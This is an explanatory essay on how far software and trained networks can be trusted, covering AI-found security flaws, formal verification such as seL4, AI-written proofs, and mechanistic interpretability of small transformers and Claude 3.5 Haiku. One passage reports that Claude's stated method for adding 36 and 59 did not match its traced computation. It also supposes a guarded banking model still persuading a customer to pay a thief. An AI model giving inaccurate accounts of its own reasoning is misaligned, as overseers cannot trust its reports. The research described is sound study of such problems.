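People often trust widely used software because many others have read and used it. In 2026, the flaws that AI models found gave a rough measure of how much these readers had overlooked. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's effort to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic reports that in the project's first weeks, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand flaws that it rated high or critical. The company says that fixing flaws quickly enough is now harder than finding them.

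A smaller example comes from an advertisement in Osmani's newsletter, so it deserves some caution. The software company Teleport says that 13 of its engineers used AI models to search its own code and, in one quarter, found nearly twice as many serious security flaws as in the previous two years. If the new flaws had all been there during those two years, the earlier work had found only about a third of the serious flaws the company now knows of.

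These discoveries show that a lack of new reports was poor evidence that no serious flaws remained, although the earlier reading may have removed a great many others. Most people who read code want to repair or extend something and don't examine every line for ways to attack it. Readers with similar training may also overlook the same things, which makes it hard to estimate how much they have missed.

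Suppose one reader finds 20 flaws in the bank's code, a second finds 15, and ten flaws are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's flaws, so perhaps the second reader's 15 are half of all the flaws there are:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the readers have found 25 flaws, so about five should remain. But this calculation assumes that the readers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If the code also contains 100 flaws of a kind that neither reader would recognise, their lists won't change and the estimated total will still be 30.

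An audit by an AI model has the same limitation. If the model finds nothing, the bank has some reason to think that its code contains few flaws of the kinds this model is good at finding. Next year's model may find flaws that this one missed. An attacker also has a much easier task than the bank, because one remaining flaw is enough for a theft.

### Publishing the code

Even someone who reads every line of a program's source code has to trust the tools that turn it into machine instructions. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could add a backdoor to the programs it translates, and carry the same behavior into new versions of itself, without leaving any trace in the source code. Contag and colleagues avoided this problem by examining the machine instructions directly.

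The idea that organisations should publish their code so that the public can hold them to account faces a similar difficulty. "Accountable Algorithms" (2017), by Joshua Kroll and several colleagues, argues that disclosing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. Kroll later argued that no system is beyond understanding.

Publishing code isn't sufficient because readers may be unable to work out what the code will do, and because published code doesn't prove that an organisation used it for a particular decision, or show which data the organisation used. If the bank published its two-line rule, a customer whose payment it had held still couldn't tell whether the bank had applied that rule or a different one to her.

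An organisation can use cryptography to commit itself to a rule in advance and later prove that a decision followed it, without disclosing the rule. The bank could show the customer that it had treated her by the same rule as everyone else, and thieves would not learn the limit from the proof. Someone would still have to examine whether the rule was fair, because the proof would establish only that the bank had followed it.

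Researchers showed how Volkswagen's cheating worked even though neither Volkswagen nor Bosch had published the source code. NASA had Toyota's source code, but the question remained open. Access to code in some form was still very valuable in both cases. Volkswagen's cars had passed official tests for years despite the cheating, and Barr could check what NASA had been told about the Camry's memory only because he could read its software.

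## What a mathematical proof can establish about code and networks

The bank's hardest question for its auditor was whether any payment could skip a check that should apply to it. Reading and testing the code rarely settle such a question, but formal verification can cover every combination of circumstances. It is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

### Proving a program correct

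*Program Verification* explains one method with a program that computes factorials. The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and mathematicians define 0! as 1. The specification is separate from the program: given any whole number M that is not negative, the program must stop with A equal to M!. The program itself could look like this:

```
A = 1
N = M
while N is not 0:
    A = N * A
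    N = N - 1
```

When M is 4, A and N start at 1 and 4, then become 4 and 3, 12 and 2, 24 and 1, and finally 24 and 0. To prove the program right for every M, someone has to find an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here it is A × N! = M!, and the proof has three steps:

- At the start, A is 1 and N is M, so the invariant reads 1 × M! = M!, which is true.
- If the invariant is true before a repetition, it is true afterwards, because (N × A) × (N − 1)! equals A × N!.
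- When the loop stops, N is 0, so A × 0! = M!, which means that A is M!.

The loop must stop because N falls by one each time. This short proof covers infinitely many values of M, which testing could not do. According to McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing proved a small program correct by this method in the late 1940s.

For larger programs, people write the proof in a formal language and run it through a checker, a program that accepts each step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic.

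The proof still depends on assumptions, such as that A can be a whole number of any size. The usual integers in many programming languages stop at 2,147,483,647, and 13! is 6,227,020,800. A version that used those integers would give a wrong answer for 13, even though every step of the proof is correct. The programmer would have to limit M to at most 12 or include the computer's actual arithmetic in the proof.

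The specification can be wrong too. Suppose the bank specifies that it will hold every payment made within a day of a change to the customer's phone number. Anyone who tries to prove that the code does this will get stuck at the solicitors' exemption and discover the gap. But if the person writing the specification copies the exemption into it, the proof will succeed and the thief can still send the money to the crooked solicitor.

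### Rice's theorem

Mathematicians have shown that no program can do all this for every other program. The blogger pron's *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a short proof for one such task, determining whether a program ever stops. Suppose a program H could always do this. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When G is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that it will stop, and stops if H's answer is that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

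In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no single program can always tell which ones have it. For example, suppose the bank had a perfect detector for programs that ever release a held payment. The bank could take an unrelated program and write a new one that runs it and then releases a held payment. The new program would release the payment only if the unrelated one stopped, so the detector could be used to tell whether any unrelated program stops, which no program can always do.

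Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as with the factorials. A verification tool can also return "don't know", and programmers can restrict how they write code so that it stays easy to analyse. In practice, the main obstacle has been the amount of work that proofs take.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault there can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they verified a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C. The proof has 200,000 lines, about 27 for each line of verified code, and would fill about 3,500 printed pages.

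The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and nine into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does for the programs that run on it, and a more detailed one of how it does so. They then proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one allows. If the team's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, even if a malicious program runs on it.

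Other work on the kernel had found 16 defects in its C code before the team began the proof about that code in earnest. Through the proof, the team found another 144, mostly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and places that someone had forgotten to update. Many of these 144 could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the kernel's start-up code were correct. The team has since extended the proofs to the machine instructions and to security properties for some versions of the kernel. According to seL4's website, nobody has found a departure from the specification in verified code since 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in the start-up code and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own account, but it is strong evidence because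 people have used the kernel for over a decade and the same developers made mistakes in the parts without a proof.

Small changes to verified code can require a lot of new proof work. One new feature affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and took about a person-year to verify again. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, verifying a browser of ten million lines would take about 15,000 person-years, assuming its parts interact no more than those of a small kernel.

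### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep data on several machines at once, and their developers had proved them correct. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and tested it with damaged network traffic and failing disks. They found 16 bugs:

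| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disks | 11 | Verdi expected each request to arrive in one piece and could crash when it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification or test case | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out a repeated request only once |
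| Verified protocols | 0 | |

A protocol here is the set of rules the machines follow to keep their data in agreement. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol errors among the known bugs of mature, unverified systems. They spent more than eight months on the verified systems and looked specifically for protocol errors, but found none. With only three prototypes and 16 bugs, the exact proportions mean little, but the pattern matches seL4's history, in which the defects also turned up outside the verified code.

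The gap in IronFleet's specification would matter a great deal to a bank. A system could meet such a specification and still pay £500 twice if a network fault duplicated a customer's payment request.

### The dispute over proofs and programs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that nobody would ever verify a working system of realistic size, which nobody had yet done. They started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, who retell it in their own words, generalise it and use it in other work. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's mistaken proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years.

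De Millo and colleagues argued that this process could not work for programs, because a proof about a program is long and shallow and "nobody is ever going to read it." They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". They thought the programmer would still not know how reliable the program was, and that for a real program the message would never appear.

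seL4 refutes that last prediction. The claim that an unread proof is worthless fares little better, because a checker can find the mistakes in reasoning that mathematicians find by reading one another's work. Colleagues still have to examine the checker and the specification, but these are much shorter than the proof. A reader can also examine the same checker once and rely on it for thousands of proofs.

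Two of their other objections have lasted. One is that programs keep changing, which made a lot of work for seL4's developers. The other is that people start with an informal idea of what they want, and no formal proof can show that a specification captures it. Forty years later, in *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) raised this again, asking who proves that the specification is correct. He also repeated that a good proof should explain why something is true, which a checker can't test for.

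The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument against verification in 1988, in an article also called *Program verification*. He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process. Chips can overheat and wires can break, and no deduction from the program's text can rule that out. He concluded that a proof could never guarantee how a program will perform.

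In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a claim that nobody made. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had made it. Hoare had written that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone.

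*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) gave the most useful reply, which is that a theorem about a program is really about a mathematical model of the computer and applies to the real machine only as far as the model fits. The same is true when engineers calculate the load on a bridge. Barwise thought that models of computers fit unusually well, but that models of users and their surroundings do not. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether.

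Fetzer was right that a proof can't guarantee what a machine will do, so the proof's assumptions need testing, but the proof is still worth having. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed at the places where verified code meets everything else, and these tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

### Proofs that AI agents write

In 2026, AI agents wrote machine-checked proofs of two famous theorems that mathematicians had already proved by hand. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom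 Math's staff, finished it in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and formalizing it exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

A mathematician can rely on either machine-checked proof without reading it, but has to read the statement it proves. Fermat's Last Theorem is short, but a small mistake in the formal version could still ruin it. The theorem says: if n is a whole number above 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If someone left out the word "positive", the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The checker would then reject any attempted proof, and the mistake would be noticed. If someone instead replaced "above 2" with "above 2 and below 3", the statement would be true because there is no whole number between 2 and 3, and the checker would accept a proof that established nothing about the equation.

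The statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes much more effort to check. It lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and a reader has to confirm that the formal definition of each one matches what mathematicians mean by its name.

AI models also write programs together with proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in a verified form of Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, which mathematicians also use for proofs. Models have improved a great deal since, so they would probably score much higher now. But each task came with its specification, so the results don't show whether a model can work out what a program ought to do.

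If AI makes proofs easy to produce, the bank could ask a model for new payment checks and accept them only if they came with a proof. A programmer who had read the specification but neither the code nor the proof could predict that the bank would hold certain payments. She could also have the code changed fairly safely, because the checker would reject any version that no longer met the specification. But she couldn't explain how the code reached a decision, or learn from the proof why the limit was 9,000.

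### Proofs about trained networks

A trained network is also a program, so people can prove things about it. The simplest way is to run it on every possible input, as the bank could do with its classifier, which has four million kinds of payment to classify. Someone who has looked at the weights can write a proof that takes less computation.

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the classifier holds every payment of £9,000 or more to a new payee. The weights for the amount and for the number of payments that day are positive in both sums, and both sums count positively towards the score, so a larger amount or a busier day can never lower the score. The bank therefore only has to check the lowest-scoring case, which is a payment of exactly £9,000 that is the customer's first of the day. It scores 1.18, which is above zero, so the classifier holds that payment and all the others. This one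 calculation replaces millions and also covers payments too large for the original list.

A shortcut can also weaken the result. If the bank ignores the second sum, which can only raise the score, it can still prove that the classifier holds a customer's fifth payment of the day to a new payee if the amount is at least about £5,315. The classifier actually starts to hold such payments at about £4,530, so the proof is correct but does not cover payments between those two amounts.

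In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running a network on all of them proves exactly how often it is right, and the average was 99.92 per cent. But each extra number in the input would multiply the number of inputs to check by 64.

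The researchers then worked out how the networks do the task. A network gives each of the four numbers a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number. A 50 therefore gets nearly 500 times as much weight as a 45. The network then roughly copies the number with the most weight to its output.

Knowing this, the researchers could skip most of the inputs. Because the network combines the numbers by a weighted average, a mixture of 7 and 12 can't push it further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two could alone. So if the network is right about the inputs 7, 7, 50, 30 and 12, 12, 50, 30, it is also right about 7, 12, 50, 30. The researchers therefore had to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. To shorten the proof further, they treated all sufficiently small numbers as if each were the worst one, and replaced part of the network's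 arithmetic with a simple pattern.

| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 per cent |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | At least 95.31 per cent |
| Also group the small numbers and assume the worst | 2 million | At least 70.2 per cent |

The networks were equally accurate in all three cases, and only the accuracy that the researchers could prove fell. With some of the crudest shortcuts, they could guarantee an accuracy of almost zero. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the simple pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends judging explanations of networks by such proofs, since a mistaken or vague explanation leads to a weak guarantee or a long proof.

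The main difficulty comes from the small irregularities the explanation leaves out. A proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides by the same team, gives an example in which four tables of weights are multiplied together. The team needed an upper limit on a quantity that was actually about 1.8, but when they handled the tables one at a time, they could prove only that it was at most about 97.

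The team has since applied the method to small networks that do other kinds of arithmetic. The networks in the 2024 paper had one layer, while large language models have dozens, and the team's slides list the growth of these errors from layer to layer as an unsolved problem. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates that assume the irregularities behave typically, but these would not be proofs. Most earlier work on larger networks proves something narrower, for instance that no tiny change to one picture will alter how a network classifies it.

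### Why a language model has no full specification

Even with better methods of proof, someone would still have to decide what to prove. "Return the largest of the four numbers" is a complete specification, but nobody can write one for a model that people ask for poems, medical advice and summaries of complaints. It would have to define formally what makes a summary fair and a medical answer true, which would require including a great deal of knowledge about people and the world. Hinsen (2023) notes in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* that detailed specifications rarely exist even for ordinary software, because they take so much work to write, verify and maintain.

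Developers can state some goals exactly, such as how well a model should predict the next word in a fixed collection of text. But that text can include falsehoods, and a model that predicted it perfectly could still give bad advice.

A more practical choice is to specify only what the model must never cause. The bank could let a language model answer customers and request payments, but pass every request through a short program that holds any payment above £9,000 to a new payee. A proof about that program would remain valid whatever the model requested, just as seL4's proof does even when the programs running on it are malicious. The proof would not cover what the model tells customers, so the model could still persuade one of them to send £8,900 to a thief.

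## How researchers work out what a trained network computes

Researchers can take a network apart to see how it works even when nobody can write a specification for it. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which is what Contag and colleagues did with Volkswagen's engine software. In his comparison, the weights are like the machine instructions, and the layout of the network is like the processor that runs them. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes along the way, are like the contents of the computer's memory.

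Researchers can inspect and alter a network much as reverse engineers can a program. They can read every weight exactly, run the same input twice and get the same activations, or stop the network halfway, change one number and let it continue. Olah also points out that reverse engineers understand a program by reading its instructions rather than trying every input. The instructions are far shorter than a list of all the program's answers would be, and a network's weights are also a finite description.

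The comparison is weaker when it comes to dividing the system into parts. Volkswagen's machine instructions came from source code in which programmers had given each variable a name and a purpose. A compiler drops the names but often leaves the variables in separate places in memory. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says that with a trained network "there was never anything like source code in the middle". The activations may still divide into parts with separate meanings, but no programmer made sure that they would. Olah thinks finding such parts is arguably the central task, because an instruction to add 5 to x means little to someone who doesn't know what x is.

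### Features, circuits and interventions

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes reverse engineering as breaking a system into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Many of a network's neurons, which are small calculations like the two sums in the bank's classifier, respond to several unrelated things, probably because of superposition. This makes neurons hard to use as the parts, though they seem the obvious choice.

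A small example shows how a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose it has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is about bridges, cricket or tax. It could use these patterns:

```
bridges    1.00    0.00
cricket   -0.50    0.87
tax       -0.50   -0.87
```

To check for a topic, a later part of the network multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that topic's pattern and adds the results. For a text about tax, the check for tax gives 1 and the other two give about −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only tax. If a text is about both bridges and cricket, and the network stores the sum of their patterns, the checks for bridges and cricket each give only 0.5. The method therefore works best when the topics rarely occur together. Anyone who watched only the first stored number would see it respond to all three topics.

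A feature is therefore often a pattern across many neurons. To find such patterns, researchers train a second network to reproduce the first one's activations (the results of its calculations) by combining features from a much longer list of candidates. The training penalizes using many candidates at once. Researchers then label a candidate after reading the texts that make it most active. These labels can be overstated, like the names in McDermott's examples. Olah admits that "feature" is hard to define. One definition he considers is anything that would ideally get its own neuron if the network had enough of them.

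In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the company released in October 2024. They gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". They found active features that they labelled as Dallas, Texas, capitals and saying "Austin". To trace the effect of one feature on another, they multiplied the first feature's activity by the strength of the connection between them. They found a circuit, or set of connected features, in which the Dallas features strengthened the Texas features, which combined with the features for capitals to produce "Austin".

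The researchers tested their hypothesized circuit by intervening in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model evidently used the state as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating in parallel.

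### Addition modulo 113

Researchers have explained one very small network much more completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the answer is 37. The network had one layer with 512 neurons, and its dimensions imply about 227,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

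By then the network was adding much as people add hours on a clock. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a dial. Each number corresponds to an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles and ignoring any complete turns. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

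sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network uses five such dials at once. On each dial, an increase of one in the number moves the hand by k/113 of a full turn, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. On the dial with k = 14, the number 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1 degrees, so the network computes approximately:

cos(140.2° + 70.1°) = (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864

sin(140.2° + 70.1°) = (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504

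These are the cosine and sine of 210.3 degrees, the position of 37 on this dial. To turn a position into an answer, the network gives every number from 0 to 112 a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that number's position and the position of the sum. The score is 1 if the two positions match and lower otherwise.

One dial is not enough to separate the right answer from every wrong one. With k = 14, the number 45 lies only about three degrees from 37 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five dials. If each dial counts equally, which is a simplification, the totals for three possible answers are:

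| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Only the right answer can score 5, because no other number matches the position of the sum on any dial.

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. Of the 56 possible dials, only six had significant strength in the weights that take in the numbers, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula based on a single dial. When the researchers replaced the outputs of those neurons with the formulas, accuracy did not change, and a finer measure of error rose by only 3 per cent.

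The researchers also tested the explanation by removing parts of the network's final scores. The error grew much larger when they removed any one of the five dials, but fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except the five dials. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because what it left out was mostly noise that made the answers slightly worse. The explanation isn't exact, since 79 neurons fit the formulas less well. Gross and colleagues used a similar understanding of small networks to write compact proofs that guarantee the networks' accuracy.

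### Similar networks, different methods

A network can do the same task in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, and some of the networks learned a method the researchers called Pizza. These networks also place the numbers around a circle, but then find the midpoint between the two numbers they are adding.

An ordinary clock shows why this works. On a clock, 1 and 2 add up to 3, and so do 12 and 3, and 6 and 9. The midpoints of the first two pairs both lie on a line from the centre to the point halfway between 1 and 2. The midpoint of 6 and 9 lies on the same line, extended to the other side of the centre. Pairs with the same sum always have midpoints on the same line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

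The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite cause the same problem. One of the networks dealt with this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, it answered 32.8 per cent of the sums correctly, and with three it answered 91.4 per cent. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock method.

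Which method a network learned depended on small differences in its design. The Clock method multiplies numbers that come from the two inputs, and a transformer can do this with attention, the part that moves information between positions in a text. In the network that learned the Pizza method, the researchers had fixed the attention so that it could not adapt to the input. Some networks used both methods at once. A network's correct answers are therefore poor evidence of how it finds them, and researchers can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to a similar one.

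McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods are versions of the same one. In both, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on one of the dials, and the network picks the answer that the groups have in common. McCracken and colleagues compare the methods to two programs that search a map in the same order but store their lists differently. In Creel's terms, the networks would share an algorithm but carry it out in different ways. Both descriptions are useful, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed one, because only the Pizza method has trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

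Researchers can also make a network look more complicated than it is by describing it in the wrong terms. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every possible dial, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple pattern by treating each number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. The networks multiply by adding the exponents, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

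### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add while learning to predict all kinds of text. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the sum 36 + 59 and found two main routes to the answer. The first estimated the size of the result. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 strengthened a feature for sums near 92. The second worked out only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 strengthened a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

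The model also uses the last-digit feature in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published one volume a year starting in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

The model's own explanation of its method was different. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced how it had computed that 95, they found the same features as before. They explain that the model learned to do sums separately from learning to describe them. It learned the descriptions from its training text, which contains many explanations by people who carry the 1. Programmers who ask a model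 why it wrote a piece of code may likewise get an explanation that doesn't match how the model produced it.

The sum was one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts (pieces of input text) they tried. They chose examples that had worked, and even the best of these showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

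The companion paper on their method, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains some of what they missed. The researchers built a replacement model in which features take the place of neurons. In a test on a smaller language model with 18 layers, the best replacement's top prediction for the next word, or part of a word, matched the original's on half of the prompts. The test excluded words that were easy for the original to predict. For any one prompt, the researchers can add corrections that make the results match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The method also takes the original model's attention as given, so the researchers can trace what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

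Size is a further problem, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between features. The researchers usually remove about nine tenths of the parts, and the rest still explain about 80 per cent of the behaviour that the full set explains. Hundreds of parts and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers group them by hand into a simpler diagram.

### Networks with few connections

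Another approach is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a network's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They trained the networks on Python programs and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it.

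The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. At the end of the quotation, an attention component copies the kind of mark that opened it. On average, the circuits for the 20 tasks were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. The networks could still do a task when the researchers disabled everything outside its circuit, but did badly when they disabled the circuit itself.

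Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to find a fault. One network determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the network produce one closing bracket where two were needed. The network did fail in this way, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. A programmer can find a bug in much the same way, by working out from the source code which input will trigger it.

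*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that in transformers whose weights are mostly zero, people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, which they cannot do in ordinary networks.

A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary network of the same ability. Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each, and they consider it infeasible to build or fully interpret the most capable models this way. They have begun to link sparse networks to ordinary ones, so that changing a feature in the sparse network produces a matching change in the ordinary one, but they have tried this only on small models.

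### Splitting up the weights

Other researchers split an ordinary network's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. They look for a split in which only a few pieces matter for any given input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, leaving out the weights that turn words into numbers and back. The split had about 10,000 pieces in use, of which about 205 mattered at each position in a text. For example, two of the pieces together detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also used the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

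Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the pieces capture by finding the point in the original model's training when it predicted text as well as the pieces did. With all the pieces switched on, that point was 82 per cent of the way through training. With only the pieces that their method marked as important, it was about 8 to 12 per cent. The difference in prediction error is smaller than these percentages suggest, because networks learn quickly at first. The model's average error was 2.71, and it rose to only about 3 when the less important pieces were off. But much of what the model learned later in training depends on pieces that the method treated as unimportant.

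An earlier attempt did about as well on this measure with GPT-4, a far larger model, but covered only one layer. Researchers replaced that layer's activations with combinations of 16 million features, and the altered model performed as well as GPT-4 had after 10 per cent of its training.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have since applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. They combine the two approaches by connecting each piece of the weights to the features that it reads or writes. They used these pieces to recover the mechanisms of a known circuit that identifies the person who receives something in a sentence. The model is much larger than the earlier ones, but finding a known circuit is easier than explaining everything else the model does. Nobody has yet used any of these methods to explain a whole large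 language model.

### The addition network and the four tests

The network that adds modulo 113 is the trained network that researchers can best claim to understand. Anyone who knows its task can predict its correct answers without looking inside. The explanation of how it works lets researchers make harder predictions, such as what will happen if they remove one of the five dials.

Researchers can also explain an individual output. Given 100 and 50, the network answers 37 because 37 matches the position of the sum on all five dials, while 45 comes close on only some of them. With only the k = 14 dial, the network could barely distinguish 37 from 45.

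Researchers have changed the network in ways that their explanation predicted would do no harm, and the changes improved it slightly. They could test any further change on every possible input, because a computer can run the network on all 12,769 pairs in moments. An engineer who edits a large language model can't test every input, so even with a good explanation of one circuit, the engineer can't rule out damage elsewhere.

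It is harder to explain why the network works as it does. Nanda and colleagues can explain why it uses dials to add at all. Their training program penalised large weights, and the dials need smaller weights than a memorised list of answers. Without this or a similar penalty, their networks memorised answers but did not go on to learn a general method. But nobody had a reason for preferring a dial with k = 42 to one with k = 43. The bank's limit of 9,000 looked just as arbitrary until someone asked the retired manager, but there is nobody to ask about the dials.

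## How far explanations of a network can be trusted

Researchers can't check an explanation of a large language model against every possible input, as they can with the small addition network, so they need to know how the explanation might fail. It may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match the process that produced the output. It may also be incomplete, or only one of several explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

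### Tests for an explanation

Suppose a clerk says that the bank's eleven-weight classifier held a payment of 9,500 to a new payee because the amount was over 9,000. The classifier did hold the payment, but it contains no limit of 9,000, so the explanation is unfaithful. If the clerk were right, lowering the amount to 8,900 would let the payment through, but the classifier still holds it.

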